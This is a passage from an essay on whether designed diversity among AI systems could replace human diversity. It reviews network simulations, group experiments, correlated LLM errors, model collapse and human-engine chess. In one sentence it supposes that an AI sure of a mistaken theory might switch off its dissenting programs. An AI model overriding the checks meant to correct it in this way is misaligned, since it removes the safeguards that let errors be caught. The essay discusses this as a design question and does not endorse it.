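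4. The researchers update their beliefs on their own results and those of the colleagues they are linked to.
5. The simulation stops when everybody uses the old treatment, or when everybody is more than 99.99% sure that the new one is better.

In the *cycle*, the researchers form a ring and hear only from their two neighbours, while in the *complete network* everyone hears from everyone. The complete network was much faster, but the cycle found the better treatment more often, because an unlucky batch of results discourages everyone in a well-connected group at once. In a ring, the same batch discourages only a few people, and the others keep testing.

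Stubborn researchers can have a similar effect. In a 2010 version of the model, two numbers, α and β, describe each researcher's belief about a treatment. The researcher first expects a success rate of α/(α + β), then revises it to (α + s)/(α + β + n) after seeing s successes in n trials. Suppose the old treatment works half the time, and two doctors both expect the new one to work 60% of the time. The first doctor starts with α = 3 and β = 2, the second with α = 60 and β = 40. The new treatment helps only four of its first ten patients. The first doctor's estimate falls to 7/15, or about 47%, so she stops using the treatment. The second doctor's estimate falls only to 64/110, or about 58%, so he keeps using it.

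When researchers were very stubborn, the complete network became more reliable than the cycle, because nobody abandoned a treatment too early and everybody eventually saw enough data to change their minds. But when they were also poorly connected, more groups failed to agree within 10,000 rounds.

Something similar may have happened with peptic ulcers. By the late nineteenth century, some doctors suspected bacteria and others suspected excess acid. In 1954 a gastroenterologist named Palmer examined stomach tissue from more than 1,000 patients, using a stain that shows the relevant bacterium poorly. He found no bacteria living there, and most researchers dropped the bacterial explanation. A Greek doctor, John Lykoudis, nevertheless began giving ulcer patients antibiotics in 1958, by all reports very successfully, and continued even though he could not get his results published. Robin Warren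 and Barry Marshall won a Nobel Prize in 2005 for showing that a bacterium is the main cause of ulcers.

Lykoudis's stubbornness helped his patients, but it did little for the science because few other doctors saw his results. Cases like his can also mislead, since people tell stories about stubborn doctors who were right and forget the ones who clung to useless treatments.

### How narrow the effect is

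*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) repeated Zollman's simulations with a wider range of values, running each version at least 10,000 times. With ten researchers, the cycle's advantage was less than two percentage points when the new treatment worked 51% of the time, and the paper found no advantage at 52.5% or above. At those higher rates, the better treatment was so easy to identify that a bad batch of results rarely misled anyone.

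Larger groups also gained less from poor communication. With the original success rate of 50.1%, groups of 100 researchers found the better treatment in 99.12% of simulations on the complete network and in all simulations on the cycle. But they took an average of 1,977 rounds on the cycle, compared with 20 on the complete network. Poor communication helped most when there were few researchers, they collected little data in each round, and the treatments were nearly equal.

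A civilisation of millions of AI systems that pooled their data would usually be outside this range, but some of its hardest questions might still fall within it, such as whether a drug prevents a disease that affects a few dozen people a year.

Even then, there would be better remedies than isolation. Rosenstock and colleagues point out that it is odd to respond to a shortage of data by sharing less of it. Researchers could instead agree on how much evidence they need before abandoning either treatment, or deliberately keep testing both. In a related model, each agent tried the option that looked worse with a fixed probability. The cycle did better than the complete network when this probability was 5%, but the complete network did better at 35%, because the agents were then exploring enough on their own and gained from seeing everyone's results.

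The researchers in Zollman's model abandon the better treatment because each always uses the one that currently looks best. The planner in Kitcher's model would have assigned a few of them to the other treatment. Stubbornness and poor communication therefore compensate for a lack of coordination, which an AI civilisation might not suffer from. As *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* notes, the mechanisms that keep rival theories alive can also delay agreement on a successful one, and in medicine patients would go on receiving the worse treatment in the meantime.

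### What happens in real groups

Experiments on people have given conflicting answers about whether groups do better when information spreads slowly. In *Collaborative learning in networks*, Mason and Watts (2012) ran 256 web experiments in which groups of 16 people searched a map for the most rewarding position and shared what they found through different networks. On average, people who shared did better than people who searched alone. Networks that spread information quickly also did better than slow ones, although the researchers had chosen a type of complex problem that was supposed to favour slow ones.

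Derex and Boyd (2016) got the opposite result in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*. They asked 144 students, in groups of six, to develop a remedy for an imaginary virus. Each student had 72 attempts to combine ingredients three at a time, starting with six ingredients. Two of the 56 possible initial combinations unlocked a new ingredient, each beginning a separate line of discovery. One line led through A1, A2 and A3, and the other through B1, B2 and B3. To go further, a student had to combine A3 with B3.

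In half of the groups, everyone saw everyone else's results after each attempt. The other groups were split into three pairs, and for the first 36 attempts each student saw only their partner's results. After that, students took turns visiting another pair for three attempts at a time. The table shows how many of the 12 groups in each arrangement made each discovery.

| Discovery | Fully connected groups | Partly connected groups |
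|---|---|---|
| A3 | 6 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
| B3 | 4 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| Both | 0 of 12 | 7 of 12 |

All seven groups that discovered both ingredients were partly connected, and all seven went on to combine them. If the two arrangements had been equally good, the chance that all seven would be partly connected would have been about 1 in 440.

The fully connected groups did better at first. When one student found a useful ingredient, the others usually adopted it within two attempts, so the whole group worked on the same line. Switching to the other line would have meant lower scores for a while. On average, these groups made their best remedy after only 35 attempts. Most of the partly connected groups had pairs working on different lines, and the visits let them combine their discoveries.

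Derex and Boyd attribute the conflict with Mason and Watts to the difference between the tasks. On a map, a player stuck on a low hill can jump to any other position, so a group loses little by gathering on one hill. In the remedy game, nobody can reach the final discovery without the ingredients from both lines. This explanation is plausible, but Derex and Boyd designed their game to reward combining separate lines, and the experiment does not show how many real problems are like that. Some inventions clearly are, such as their example of the wheelbarrow, which combines a lever with a wheel.

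Other studies also found that the best arrangement depends on the problem. Mason, Jones and Goldstone (2008), in *Propagation of innovations in networked groups*, had people guess numbers and see their neighbours' scores. Networks made up of local cliques did better on problems that needed broad exploration, and networks with more long-distance links did better on problems that needed less. *Impact of network structure on collective learning* describes data science competitions in which groups with slow networks did significantly better in every trial, which suggests that slow networks can also help outside artificial games.

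The effect of a network's speed also depends on how people copy one another. In *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, Barkoczi and Galesic (2016) found that slow networks did better when people copied the most successful member they could see, and fast networks when people copied the most common solution. The students in the remedy game mostly copied successful players, so this finding fits Derex and Boyd's result.

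More isolation is not always better, because completely separate pairs could never have combined A3 with B3. *Divide and conquer* (Derex, Perreault and Boyd, 2018) concludes that "intermediate levels of population fragmentation maximize cultural accumulation".

### Searching without a target

People also seem to waste time pursuing things just because they are new. The computer scientists Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley tested a machine version of this habit in *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), using simulated evolution to breed programs that steered a robot through a maze. The usual method is to score each program by how close to the exit its robot finishes, then keep the best programs and vary them at random. But their hard maze had dead ends close to the exit, so a robot stuck in one scored better than a robot that turned back towards the correct route.

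Their alternative, *novelty search*, ignored the exit. It scored each program by how far its robot finished from the places where other robots had finished, using the formula

novelty = (1/k) × (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₖ),

where the d's are the distances to the k nearest finishing points, including some from earlier generations. Once many robots had finished in a dead end, finishing there earned almost nothing, and programs that went somewhere else took over.

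Novelty search solved the hard maze in 39 of 40 attempts. The usual method of aiming for the exit solved it in three, and was no better than choosing programs at random, which solved it in four.

This result depended on the maze being small and closed. When Lehman and Stanley opened the outer wall, robots could score highly for novelty by wandering off in any direction, and neither method solved the maze in more than five of 100 attempts. They also had to decide what counted as new. They compared where the robots finished, but if they had compared the number of turns each robot made, the search might have kept producing robots that spun on the spot a different number of times. People who disagree about which differences are interesting might therefore be useful to such a search, although a short formula was enough to supply the curiosity itself.

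### When a biased rule predicts better

A bias can also make predictions more accurate. Gerd Gigerenzer and Henry Brighton (2009) explained how in *Homo Heuristicus*, using a standard result from statistics:

expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise.

Here, *bias* is how far a method's average prediction, over many possible samples of data, is from the truth. *Variance* is how much its predictions change from one sample to another, and *noise* is the part of the data that no method can predict. A flexible method can fit almost any pattern, so it has little bias, but with little data it also fits patterns that are there by chance. A simple method misses some real patterns but fits fewer chance ones.

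Suppose a company runs many bakeries, and the average shop sells 200 loaves a day. The shops' long-run averages have a standard deviation of 5 loaves, and each shop's daily sales vary around its own average with a standard deviation of 20. A manager wants to estimate the long-run average of a new shop. She could always answer 200, without using any data from the shop, which gives an expected squared error of 5², or 25. Or she could use the shop's average over its first n days, which has an expected squared error of 20²/n, or 400/n. After four days this is 100, four times the error of always answering 200. The two errors are equal after 16 days, and after 100 days the error from using the shop's own average has fallen to 4.

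Gigerenzer and Brighton found the same pattern in real data. When they fitted curves to samples of daily temperatures in London, complicated curves matched the sample better, but simpler ones predicted temperatures outside it better. They also tested *take-the-best*, a rule for choosing between two options using only the most reliable clue that distinguishes them. For example, someone using it to judge which of two cities is larger might check only which one is a capital. With small samples, take-the-best often predicted better than more flexible machine-learning methods.

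This kind of bias can help a mind of any size, because even a superintelligence would be short of data if it had only four days of sales figures. But it could combine the manager's two rules. If, after n days, it gave the shop's own average a weight of n/(n + 16) and gave 200 the remaining weight, its expected squared error after four days would be 20, lower than with either rule alone. It would rely less on the company average as data accumulated, whereas a manager who always answered 200 would keep making the same error.

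Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths (2020) give a different defence of bias in *Resource-rational analysis*. They propose that people often make good use of limited time and computing power. On this account, a mind should choose the method h that gives the highest value of

expected benefit of h − expected cost of using h.

A mind that thinks this way may stop before it reaches the right answer, because a better answer wouldn't be worth the extra time and effort. Lieder and Griffiths use this to explain *anchoring*, people's tendency to make estimates that are too close to the number they started from.

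For example, the owner of a removal firm might price a new job by starting from his last quote, which is £100 too high for it. Suppose each round of thought halves the remaining error, every pound of error costs him a pound, and each round takes £5 of his time. The first four rounds save him £50, £25, £12.50 and £6.25. A fifth would save only about £3, so he should stop, with the quote still £6.25 too high. The error looks like a bias because it is always in the direction of his last quote, but removing it would cost him more than it would save.

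Suppose a machine does the same work for 10 pence a round. It should continue for nine rounds, which leaves an error of about 20 pence. The machine would gain nothing by copying the owner's bias, and if it used his estimate, it would have to correct for that bias.

Lieder and Griffiths offer their account as a way to build and test theories of human thought, and do not claim that every bias is a good use of effort. This matters because almost any mistake can look sensible if someone simply assumes that avoiding it would take too much time or effort. The account is more convincing when researchers measure that time or effort separately, for instance by giving people more time and checking whether the bias shrinks.

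### Which inefficiencies would help a larger mind

Some of these habits would therefore help any searcher, others help only one that is short of computing power or cannot coordinate its efforts, and some mistakes help nobody. Which group a habit belongs to can depend on the circumstances, so the table gives typical cases.

| Habit | Whom it helps | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a second approach going when another looks better | Any searcher | Early results can mislead |
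| Working apart for a time, then combining results | Any searcher, if separate lines can be combined | Constant copying leads everyone along one line |
| Exploring for novelty | Any searcher, if the direct route is a trap | Measured progress can lead to a dead end |
| Leaning towards a simple rule when data are few | Any searcher | Flexible rules fit accidents |
| Repeating somebody else's experiment | Any searcher, if the first result may be wrong | A second attempt can reveal the mistake |
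| Stopping near the first guess | A limited searcher | More thought costs more than it saves |
| Refusing to change one's mind, in a group with no planner | A limited searcher | Somebody has to keep testing the unpopular option |
| Taking a month over a day's sums | Nobody | The delay adds no information |
| Adding fractions by adding the tops and then the bottoms | Nobody | The method gives wrong answers, and always the same ones |

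An AI could reproduce every habit in the first group. It could tell some of its copies to keep testing the less promising drug, stop others from communicating for a month, or reward a program for novelty. Developers already build variety into some AI systems.

Derex and Boyd's experiment is better evidence for doing this than for keeping people. Derex and Boyd assigned students to the two arrangements at random, so the partly connected groups presumably succeeded because of how they communicated, not because their members were unusually stubborn or original.

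Isolated copies of one program would still need some way to become different. In three of the 12 partly connected groups, all three pairs followed the same line and had nothing to combine. If each pair chose between two lines by tossing a coin, this would happen a quarter of the time, or in about three groups out of 12. If each pair instead had a 90% chance of choosing the A line, it would happen 73% of the time. An AI that knew about both lines could assign copies to each, but otherwise it would have to rely on random variation.

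People who control their own laboratories might have one advantage over programmed dissenters, because they can keep testing ideas that an AI rejects. An AI that was confident in a mistaken theory might decide that testing the alternatives was a waste and switch the dissenting programs off. Lykoudis, by contrast, kept prescribing antibiotics although the experts disagreed and the authorities eventually fined him. But an AI could also give some of its programs a fixed budget that it could not withdraw. It would then need independent people only if it could not trust itself to keep to that arrangement, or if all its programs tended to dismiss the same ideas.

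## How alike AI systems think, and whether their users grow alike

An AI civilisation could not rely on its own programs for dissent if they all dismissed the same ideas. Today's language models tend to make the same mistakes, even when different companies built them. But researchers have found several ways to make AI systems vary. Some evidence also suggests that people who work with AI are producing more similar work.

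### Wrong in the same way

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a question wrong. On one public leaderboard, where 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options each, they did so about 60% of the time. If they had chosen at random among the three wrong options, they would have agreed a third of the time. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance.

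Some of this agreement may arise because certain wrong answers are tempting to anyone. Many pupils, for example, independently add 1/2 and 1/3 and get 2/5. Testing people on the same questions would show how much of the agreement is specific to AI, but Kim and colleagues did not do this for the leaderboard questions.

Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even if they came from different companies. On the first leaderboard, the paper's statistical model predicts that two models of average accuracy from different companies will give the same wrong answer to about 60% of the questions they both get wrong. If both are one standard deviation more accurate than average, it predicts about 74%.

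Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend using a measure that allows for accuracy. Two very good models will agree on most questions simply because both are usually right. The measure therefore asks how much of the possible agreement beyond chance actually occurs:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

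If two models each get 90% of ten-option questions right and their errors are unrelated, both will be right on 81% of the questions and they will choose the same wrong option on about 0.1%, so chance agreement is about 0.811. If they actually agree on 90%, κ is 0.089/0.189, or about 0.47. The full version of κ also uses the probability each model gives to each option. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. κ was higher in the more accurate groups.

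Both studies used models that are now old, but newer models also share many errors with one another. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) asked models to judge which of two answers was better. On one benchmark, leading models from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among Google's Gemini models, so changing supplier did little to make the judges more independent. A correlation of 0.42 still leaves AI systems considerable room to correct one another. If the earlier averaging example had assumed 0.42 instead of 0.8, averaging across a large group would have removed more than half of a single system's error variance.

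Voting works poorly when most of the voters share a misconception. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, but if the questions had four options, 15 models guessing at random would include at least one right answer 98.7% of the time.

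The questions that every model gets wrong are more informative, because no way of choosing among the models' answers can get those right. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 mathematics problems. Every model failed on the same 17, or 5.2%. They also all failed on 7.9% of a set of programming tasks and 12.7% of a set of graduate-level science questions asked without multiple-choice options.

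Correlations between pairs of models don't determine how often all the models fail together. For example, three models could each be wrong on half of all questions, with no correlation between any two. If either exactly one model or all three fail on each question, with the four possibilities equally likely, all three fail together on a quarter of the questions. If instead either exactly two models or none fail on each question, again with equal chances, the three never fail together. In Chen's mathematics data, estimates based on the pairwise figures predicted that all the models would fail on a little over 2% of the problems, less than half the actual rate.

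Chen's paper is a preprint by one author at a company, and 17 problems is a small number, some of which might have wrong answers in the answer key. But if the result holds up, an AI civilisation would have most to gain from a different kind of thinker on shared failures like these, provided that thinker did not fail on them too.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared AI systems with people more directly. Three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, forecast the answers to 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while Spiro cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for people. This comparison probably exaggerates the difference. Spiro defined a forecast's error as its probability minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), so two forecasters who always answered 50% would have perfectly correlated errors without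 sharing any false belief. The human figure came from other research, where this effect may have been smaller.

Spiro also found that before ChatGPT's release, human forecasters were biased on much the same topics as the models. This is weak evidence because it covers only five topics, but it fits the earlier suggestion that an AI trained on human writing might share human blind spots.

### Answers that cannot be wrong

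Many tasks have no single right answer, and a society might want varied answers to them, either for their own sake or as a source of later ideas. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. They measured how similar two answers were with a program that converts each text into a list of numbers, giving similar lists to texts with similar meanings. Identical texts score 1, and answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

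When one model answered the same request repeatedly, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models had average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models sometimes used the same phrases when writing an advertisement for phone cases.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the single-model measurement on 15 newer models and got almost the same result, an average of 0.805. But they argued that the comparison with unrelated requests was too easy. A metaphor comparing time to a river and one comparing it to a thief express different ideas, but both are short, are about time and use similar language, and such pairs typically score about 0.7. Depending on how they identified different ideas, 20% to 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8. Pairs from the original study did so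 two to three times as often, so some sameness remained after this correction.

The newer models used a river in 80.5% of their metaphors about time. Human writers might do so nearly as often, because people have compared time to a river since antiquity. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small trial with paid human writers to find out, but they suspected that AI had written most of the submissions and did not use them as a baseline.

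*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) describes a study by Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett in which models' answers to standard creativity tests were much more alike than people's, even after allowing for how the answers were structured. According to *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026), Moon and colleagues found that the variety added by each new essay fell faster for essays by models than for essays by people. An AI that asked one of today's models for a thousand essays would therefore get less variety than it might expect.

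Different companies' models may be growing more alike. Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, tested 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. When asked for unusual uses of everyday objects, such as a shoe, models from different companies gave answers whose average distance (1 minus their similarity) fell from about 0.50 for the earliest models to below 0.40 for the latest. On the requests from *Artificial Hivemind*, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. Patel and colleagues scored each model's whole list of uses as one text, so newer models might look more alike partly because they write longer lists or lay them out in the same way.

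Asking for originality helps a little. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling images, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily have been chance. *IDEAFix* (2026) similarly found that prompts could make individual ideas rarer, but models from different companies still drew on the same range of ideas, mostly about digital technology.

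### Differences that help a model

Models can learn from one another's differences. In one experiment, Goel and colleagues trained larger models on answers supplied by smaller ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. The larger models' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, and they gained most on tasks where the two models in a pair had made different mistakes. The smaller models had already trained on the tasks and began about four percentage points ahead, so the result doesn't show weaker models improving stronger ones.

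Training by the smaller models also helped the larger ones answer questions they would otherwise have missed. Goel and colleagues looked at questions that the small model got right and the large one would have got wrong even after training on the correct answers. The large model trained by the small one got 42% of these right.

A single model can also contain something like a debate. Reasoning models are trained to write out their working before they answer. Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, examined the working of two such models on 8,262 problems. Both posed and answered questions, changed viewpoint and reconciled conflicting views more often than similar models without this training, even when the working was equally long. Another AI system identified separate voices in the text, including five in one chemistry problem, among them a sceptical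 one that kept rechecking the assumptions.

To test whether such conversation improves accuracy, Kim and colleagues altered a small reasoning model's internal activity while it worked. They strengthened a pattern associated with expressions of surprise in conversation, such as "Oh!", while the model attempted 1,024 arithmetic puzzles. Each puzzle involved combining given numbers to reach a target, such as making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, where one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Strengthening the pattern raised accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8%, and pushing it in the opposite direction lowered accuracy to 23.8%.

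This is good evidence that the change improved accuracy on these puzzles, but not that differing perspectives caused the improvement. The altered model also checked its work much more often, which doesn't require more than one perspective. A separate experiment in the same paper tested dialogue more directly. Small models first trained on conversations learned to solve the puzzles faster than models first trained on monologues, especially early in training.

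Either way, all the voices come from one model trained on one set of data. An internal debate can uncover a mistake in arithmetic but, like the flood advisers, it cannot supply a fact missing from the records.

### Learning without human examples

Self-play can produce knowledge that no human example contained. AlphaZero, a program that Google DeepMind introduced in 2017, started with the rules of chess and played at random. It then played 44 million games against itself and adjusted its play towards the moves that led to wins. After about four hours on thousands of specialised chips, it was stronger than Stockfish, a champion chess program.

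AlphaZero still had blind spots, and in 2023 Tom Zahavy and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to remove some of them by training a league of AlphaZero players to play differently from one another as well as to win. Together, the players solved twice as many difficult puzzles as AlphaZero did. The puzzles included drawn positions that chess programs tend to misjudge but that a person can often recognise as draws. This is some of the best evidence that designed variety could substitute for human variety, because the designed players overcame weaknesses of a kind that people do not share. But useful variety is unusually easy to train in chess, because the rules settle who has won.

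Another method, *evolutionary program search*, works on any problem for which someone can write an automatic test. In AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, language models propose changes to a computer program and the test scores each new version. The system keeps high-scoring programs as starting points. It also maintains partly separate populations of programs so that one early success does not dominate the search. The separated pairs in Derex and Boyd's experiment similarly kept two lines of discovery going.

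AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, one fewer than a well-known method from 1969 requires. On a set of more than 50 mathematical problems, it matched the best known result about 75% of the time and improved on it about 20% of the time. In a later study of 67 problems, mathematicians including Terence Tao reported that it usually rediscovered the best known solution and sometimes found a better one. People chose the problems and decided how to score the answers, but the search got much of its useful variety from models that tend to produce similar ideas. This worked because the test could reject many poor variations for each good one it kept.

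### When models learn from their own output

Without such a test, self-generated data can make a model worse. In *model collapse*, models gradually lose accuracy and variety as each generation learns from the output of the last. Rare cases tend to disappear first. If one writer in 1,000 uses an unusual form of argument, a random sample of 1,000 texts has about a 37% chance of missing it. A model trained only on a sample that missed it would never produce that form of argument, so its successors could not learn it either.

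Errors also build up when programs learn from each other's output. Imagine a program that estimates the average height of the trees in a forest from 100 measurements. It then generates 100 heights around its estimate, a second program learns from these alone, and the process repeats. If the heights in every generation have variance σ², each generation adds a sampling error with variance σ²/100. After 100 generations the total error variance is σ², so the last program's estimate is no more reliable than measuring a single tree.

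Keeping the old data almost eliminates the problem. If every program instead learns from the original measurements and all the invented heights so far, generation i adds an error variance of only σ²/(100i²), because its new data make up only 1/i of the total. The error variance after t generations is

(σ²/100) × (1 + 1/2² + 1/3² + … + 1/t²).

The sum in brackets stays below π²/6, or about 1.645, however large t becomes. After 100 generations, the estimate is still about as reliable as one made by measuring 61 trees.

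Experiments on language models show a similar pattern. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in Nature in 2024 that models trained repeatedly on their predecessors' output got steadily worse, but keeping a tenth of the original text made the decline much smaller. That year, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved that errors in a simple statistical model stay within a fixed limit if new output is added to the earlier data instead of replacing it, and found that this also prevented collapse in their tests with language models.

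The compression essay's doubts about self-generated data therefore apply best to a system that only copies its own output. AlphaZero and AlphaEvolve avoided the problem because what worked could be identified, using the rules of chess for AlphaZero and an automatic test for AlphaEvolve.

Model collapse is therefore a good reason for an AI civilisation to keep an archive of human writing, but a weaker reason to keep the writers. The archive would preserve the rare arguments people have already made, but not the ones they have yet to think of. Those new arguments are worth waiting for only if people go on thinking differently from AI systems and from one another.

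### Whether people are growing alike

Several experiments suggest that using AI makes people's work more alike. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) summarises three of them. Padmakumar and He found that people who wrote argumentative essays with a language model produced less varied essays as a group. Doshi and Hauser found that ideas from a model improved individual stories but made them more similar to one another. Anderson and colleagues found that people's ideas also became more alike when they brainstormed with AI, although each person felt more productive.

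Using AI does not always make students' essays more alike. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), some students had access to AI while they learned about a subject and wrote an essay. Their essays clearly contained AI-generated text but were no more alike than those of other students. A week later, all the students wrote without AI, and the traces of AI text were gone. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) found that AI made essays more alike in some respects and more varied in others, and that giving the AI more specific instructions could reverse one of the losses of variety.

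Most of these experiments compared what people wrote, which is different from how they think. Two students who hand in similar essays because the same program helped them may still have quite different ideas when they work alone. In that case, an AI civilisation could recover much of the lost variety by asking people for their ideas before showing them its own answer. This would not work if years of using AI had changed how people approach problems, which experiments lasting a week or two cannot rule out.

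Spiro looked for a longer-lasting effect on skilled forecasters, using 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The community's forecasts moved towards the models' later predictions, but no more than one would expect from people learning the truth as events unfolded. The study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, so it is weak evidence that forecasters were unaffected.

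In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024), which Nature accepted for publication, Hao, Xu and colleagues looked for similar effects in 41.3 million papers from six natural sciences, published between 1980 and 2025. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received 4.84 times as many citations. To measure breadth, the researchers used a program that places papers on similar topics close together in an abstract space, and measured how wide a region each batch of papers covered. Batches of papers that used AI covered a region 4.63% narrower than batches of other papers did. AI papers were also associated with 22% less engagement among scientists in follow-up work.

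They found that scientists used AI most where data were plentiful, which could explain the crowding. A biologist with an AI program has an obvious reason to study proteins that already have large databases instead of a little-studied worm. Most of the period studied came before chatbots, so the result is mainly about older kinds of machine learning and provides little evidence about whether talking to an AI makes scientists think alike.

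The result also does not show that science as a whole has become narrower. Papers that used AI made up only 0.75% of the total, and they would reduce the overall range of topics only if AI drew scientists away from other subjects. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) found that research using AI tended to be more novel, both in how it combined ideas and in what it introduced. The two findings are compatible, because each paper could be unusual in some way while most clustered around the same well-documented topics.

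People may therefore be losing some of the variety that would make them useful to an AI civilisation, but the evidence is mixed and mostly concerns what they produce. A permanent loss would weaken the case for keeping people for their ideas, because an AI would learn less from people it had made think as it did. The essay on compression gives a similar warning that interference would spoil the data.

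### A test that could settle the question

The studies above show that AI systems often fail on the same problems and that designers can make them differ. They do not show whether designed differences are as useful as human ones. To find out, researchers could collect problems that both a leading AI system and a capable person got wrong, then test whether other people or AI systems designed to differ solve more of them.

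One group would consist of AI systems designed to differ as much as possible in their training data, search methods and goals. Another would consist of people with different backgrounds, working without AI. The researchers would have to supervise them, given what Schaeffer and colleagues suspected about their paid writers. A third group would combine the two, and a fourth would contain identical copies of the original AI system. The copies are important because some failures are due to chance. If an AI gets a certain kind of problem wrong half the time at random, a second attempt will solve about half of its failures without any added diversity.

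The test should use new problems, so that nobody could have read the answers beforehand, and the answers should be easy to check. Each group should have the same budget, including the cost of designing the AI systems and supporting the people.

The number of problems each group solved would matter less than how many of the same problems both solved. Suppose that out of 200 problems, the designed systems solve 60 and the people solve 20. If 18 of the people's 20 are among the 60, people add only two solutions. If spending the people's budget on more designed systems would add five, the substitution argument holds for those problems. But if people solve 15 problems that the designed systems didn't, and the extra systems would still add only five, human variety is worth its cost.

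Researchers would have to repeat the test with each new generation of AI, because a single test would apply only to the systems of its day. Each time, they would need problems hard enough to defeat the latest system. If the number of solutions that only people found fell steadily towards zero, that would be strong evidence for the substitution argument. If it stayed well above zero while AI systems improved greatly, that would suggest that people have something designers do not know how to copy. The test would still leave out questions whose answers nobody can check, such as which of two cities would be better to live in, where people might disagree about which group had solved the problem.

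## What people still add to stronger AI systems

Most of the evidence on people and AI comes from simpler tests of whether a person who is worse than an AI at a task can still improve its results. The answer varies by field and depends a good deal on how the two combine their answers.

### Chess

After losing to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997, the world champion Garry Kasparov introduced *advanced chess*, in which each player consults a chess program (an *engine*) but decides which move to play. For several years, people with computers could beat computers on their own. In a 2005 online tournament open to any combination of people and machines, two American amateurs with three ordinary computers finished ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. At about the same time, the German grandmaster Arno Nickel won two games and drew a third against Hydra, then the most powerful chess computer,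 in a match that lasted many months.

Correspondence chess best shows what has happened since, because players may use any engine and can think about a move for days. Before strong engines existed, the best players won by wide margins. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Jon Edwards recalls that Hans Berliner finished the fifth world championship with 12 more wins than losses, three points ahead of anyone else. In 2016 the new champion, Leonardo Ljubicic, told The Washington Times that nobody could achieve a significant result without engines and databases. Edwards won the 32nd championship, in which 119 of the 136 games were draws. According to a report on Slashdot, human error decided some of the other 17.

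The next final may have been even closer. In a forum post, *ICCF World Championship 33 Final*, Uski (2023) counted 55 finished games, all drawn, though the games that finish first may be the most likely to be draws. Another participant predicted that the only win might come from someone miscopying the engine's move.

Edwards told American Chess Magazine (2023) that he contributed an effective way of combining human reasoning with computing power. Part of this was knowing when not to interfere, so he gave up a favourite opening that the engines rated as second-rate. But when he played White, he looked for positions with fixed pawns and room for long manoeuvres, even if the engine rated them exactly equal. A forum thread, *32nd World Correspondence Champion is an American*, quotes his account of a game he did not win, in which he spent 38 moves forcing his opponent to advance one pawn by one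 square, in "a sequence that no computer would consider or find".

All these draws are weaker evidence than they seem that people add nothing to an engine. Both sides had a person and an engine, so a useful human contribution on one side would tend to cancel a similar one on the other. Strong engines also draw with each other so often that a leading engine championship starts its games from risky, unbalanced positions, according to The Spectator Australia. A fairer test would have a person and an engine play as a team against the same engine alone, on the same hardware and from unbalanced positions. Yudkowsky and Soares state in the supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies that such teams now play worse than an engine alone, but they cite no data. This is very likely true at ordinary speeds, because a person who overrules a modern engine is usually making a mistake. People may still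 add a little in correspondence chess, but the results don't show it.

### Go

The board game Go offers better evidence of AI helping people than of people helping AI. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, partly with a move that it had calculated a human would play only one time in 10,000. *Computers and chess masters* describes a study by Choi and colleagues, who found that the quality of human players' moves was fairly stable until early 2017, when a strong free program appeared. Quality then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year and levelled off about two points higher, with younger players improving most. Korean players who had no access to the program during their army service did not improve significantly, which suggests that the program caused the change.

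Shin and colleagues asked whether people were also playing more original moves, and found that novelty went together with better decisions after superhuman Go programs arrived. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports their argument that players became more innovative themselves rather than just copying the programs.

Other evidence suggests that players copy AI a good deal. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* compares 300 years of human games with the choices of a program similar to AlphaGo's successor. Since 2017, people have chosen the same moves as the program much more often. Both findings can be true, because a move copied from an AI is new to human play at first and becomes common once other players copy it.

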